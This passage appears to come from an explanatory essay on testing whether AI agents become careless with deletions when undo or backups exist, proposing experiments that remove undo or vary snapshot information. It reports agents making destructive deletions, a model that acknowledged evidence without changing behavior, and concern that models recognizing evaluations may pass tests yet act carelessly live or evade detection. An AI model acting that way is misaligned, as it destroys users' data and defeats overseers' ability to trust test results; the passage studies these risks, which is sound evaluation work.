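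This is untested as a form of training. The nearest evidence comes from DelegationBench, where every model approved fewer actions when the task description made them irreversible. The models didn't have to find out for themselves whether a backup existed or worked.

### Taking undo away

The most direct way to test whether an agent relies on undo is to remove it after training. A tester could train one group of agents with a command that restores deleted files and another group without it, then test both groups with and without the command. If the agents trained with undo deleted more than the others when neither group had it, they would have learned to rely on it. If they deleted less without the command than with it, they would at least have noticed its absence. The published work on rollback leaves out this comparison, so nobody knows how large the effect is.

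A version based on Anthropic's replays could take fewer resources. A tester could stop an agent just before a deletion, make two copies of its context that differ only in a line saying whether the system has hourly snapshots, and let the agent continue many times from each. A careful agent should delete less often when there are no snapshots. The tester should count deletions as well as statements of concern, because Mythos 5 acknowledged stronger evidence that its target was real but did not change its behavior.

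Every such test is a simulation, so an agent that recognizes this could pass and still be careless on a live system. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, raised this problem after observing that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its evaluation environment. METR wrote that it could become more concerned if later models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection. It thinks outside testers can't rule this out before a release without deep access to the developer's internal systems. To check whether undo has made an agent careless, testers with that access could compare its test results with its deletions in real work, on systems with and without backups.
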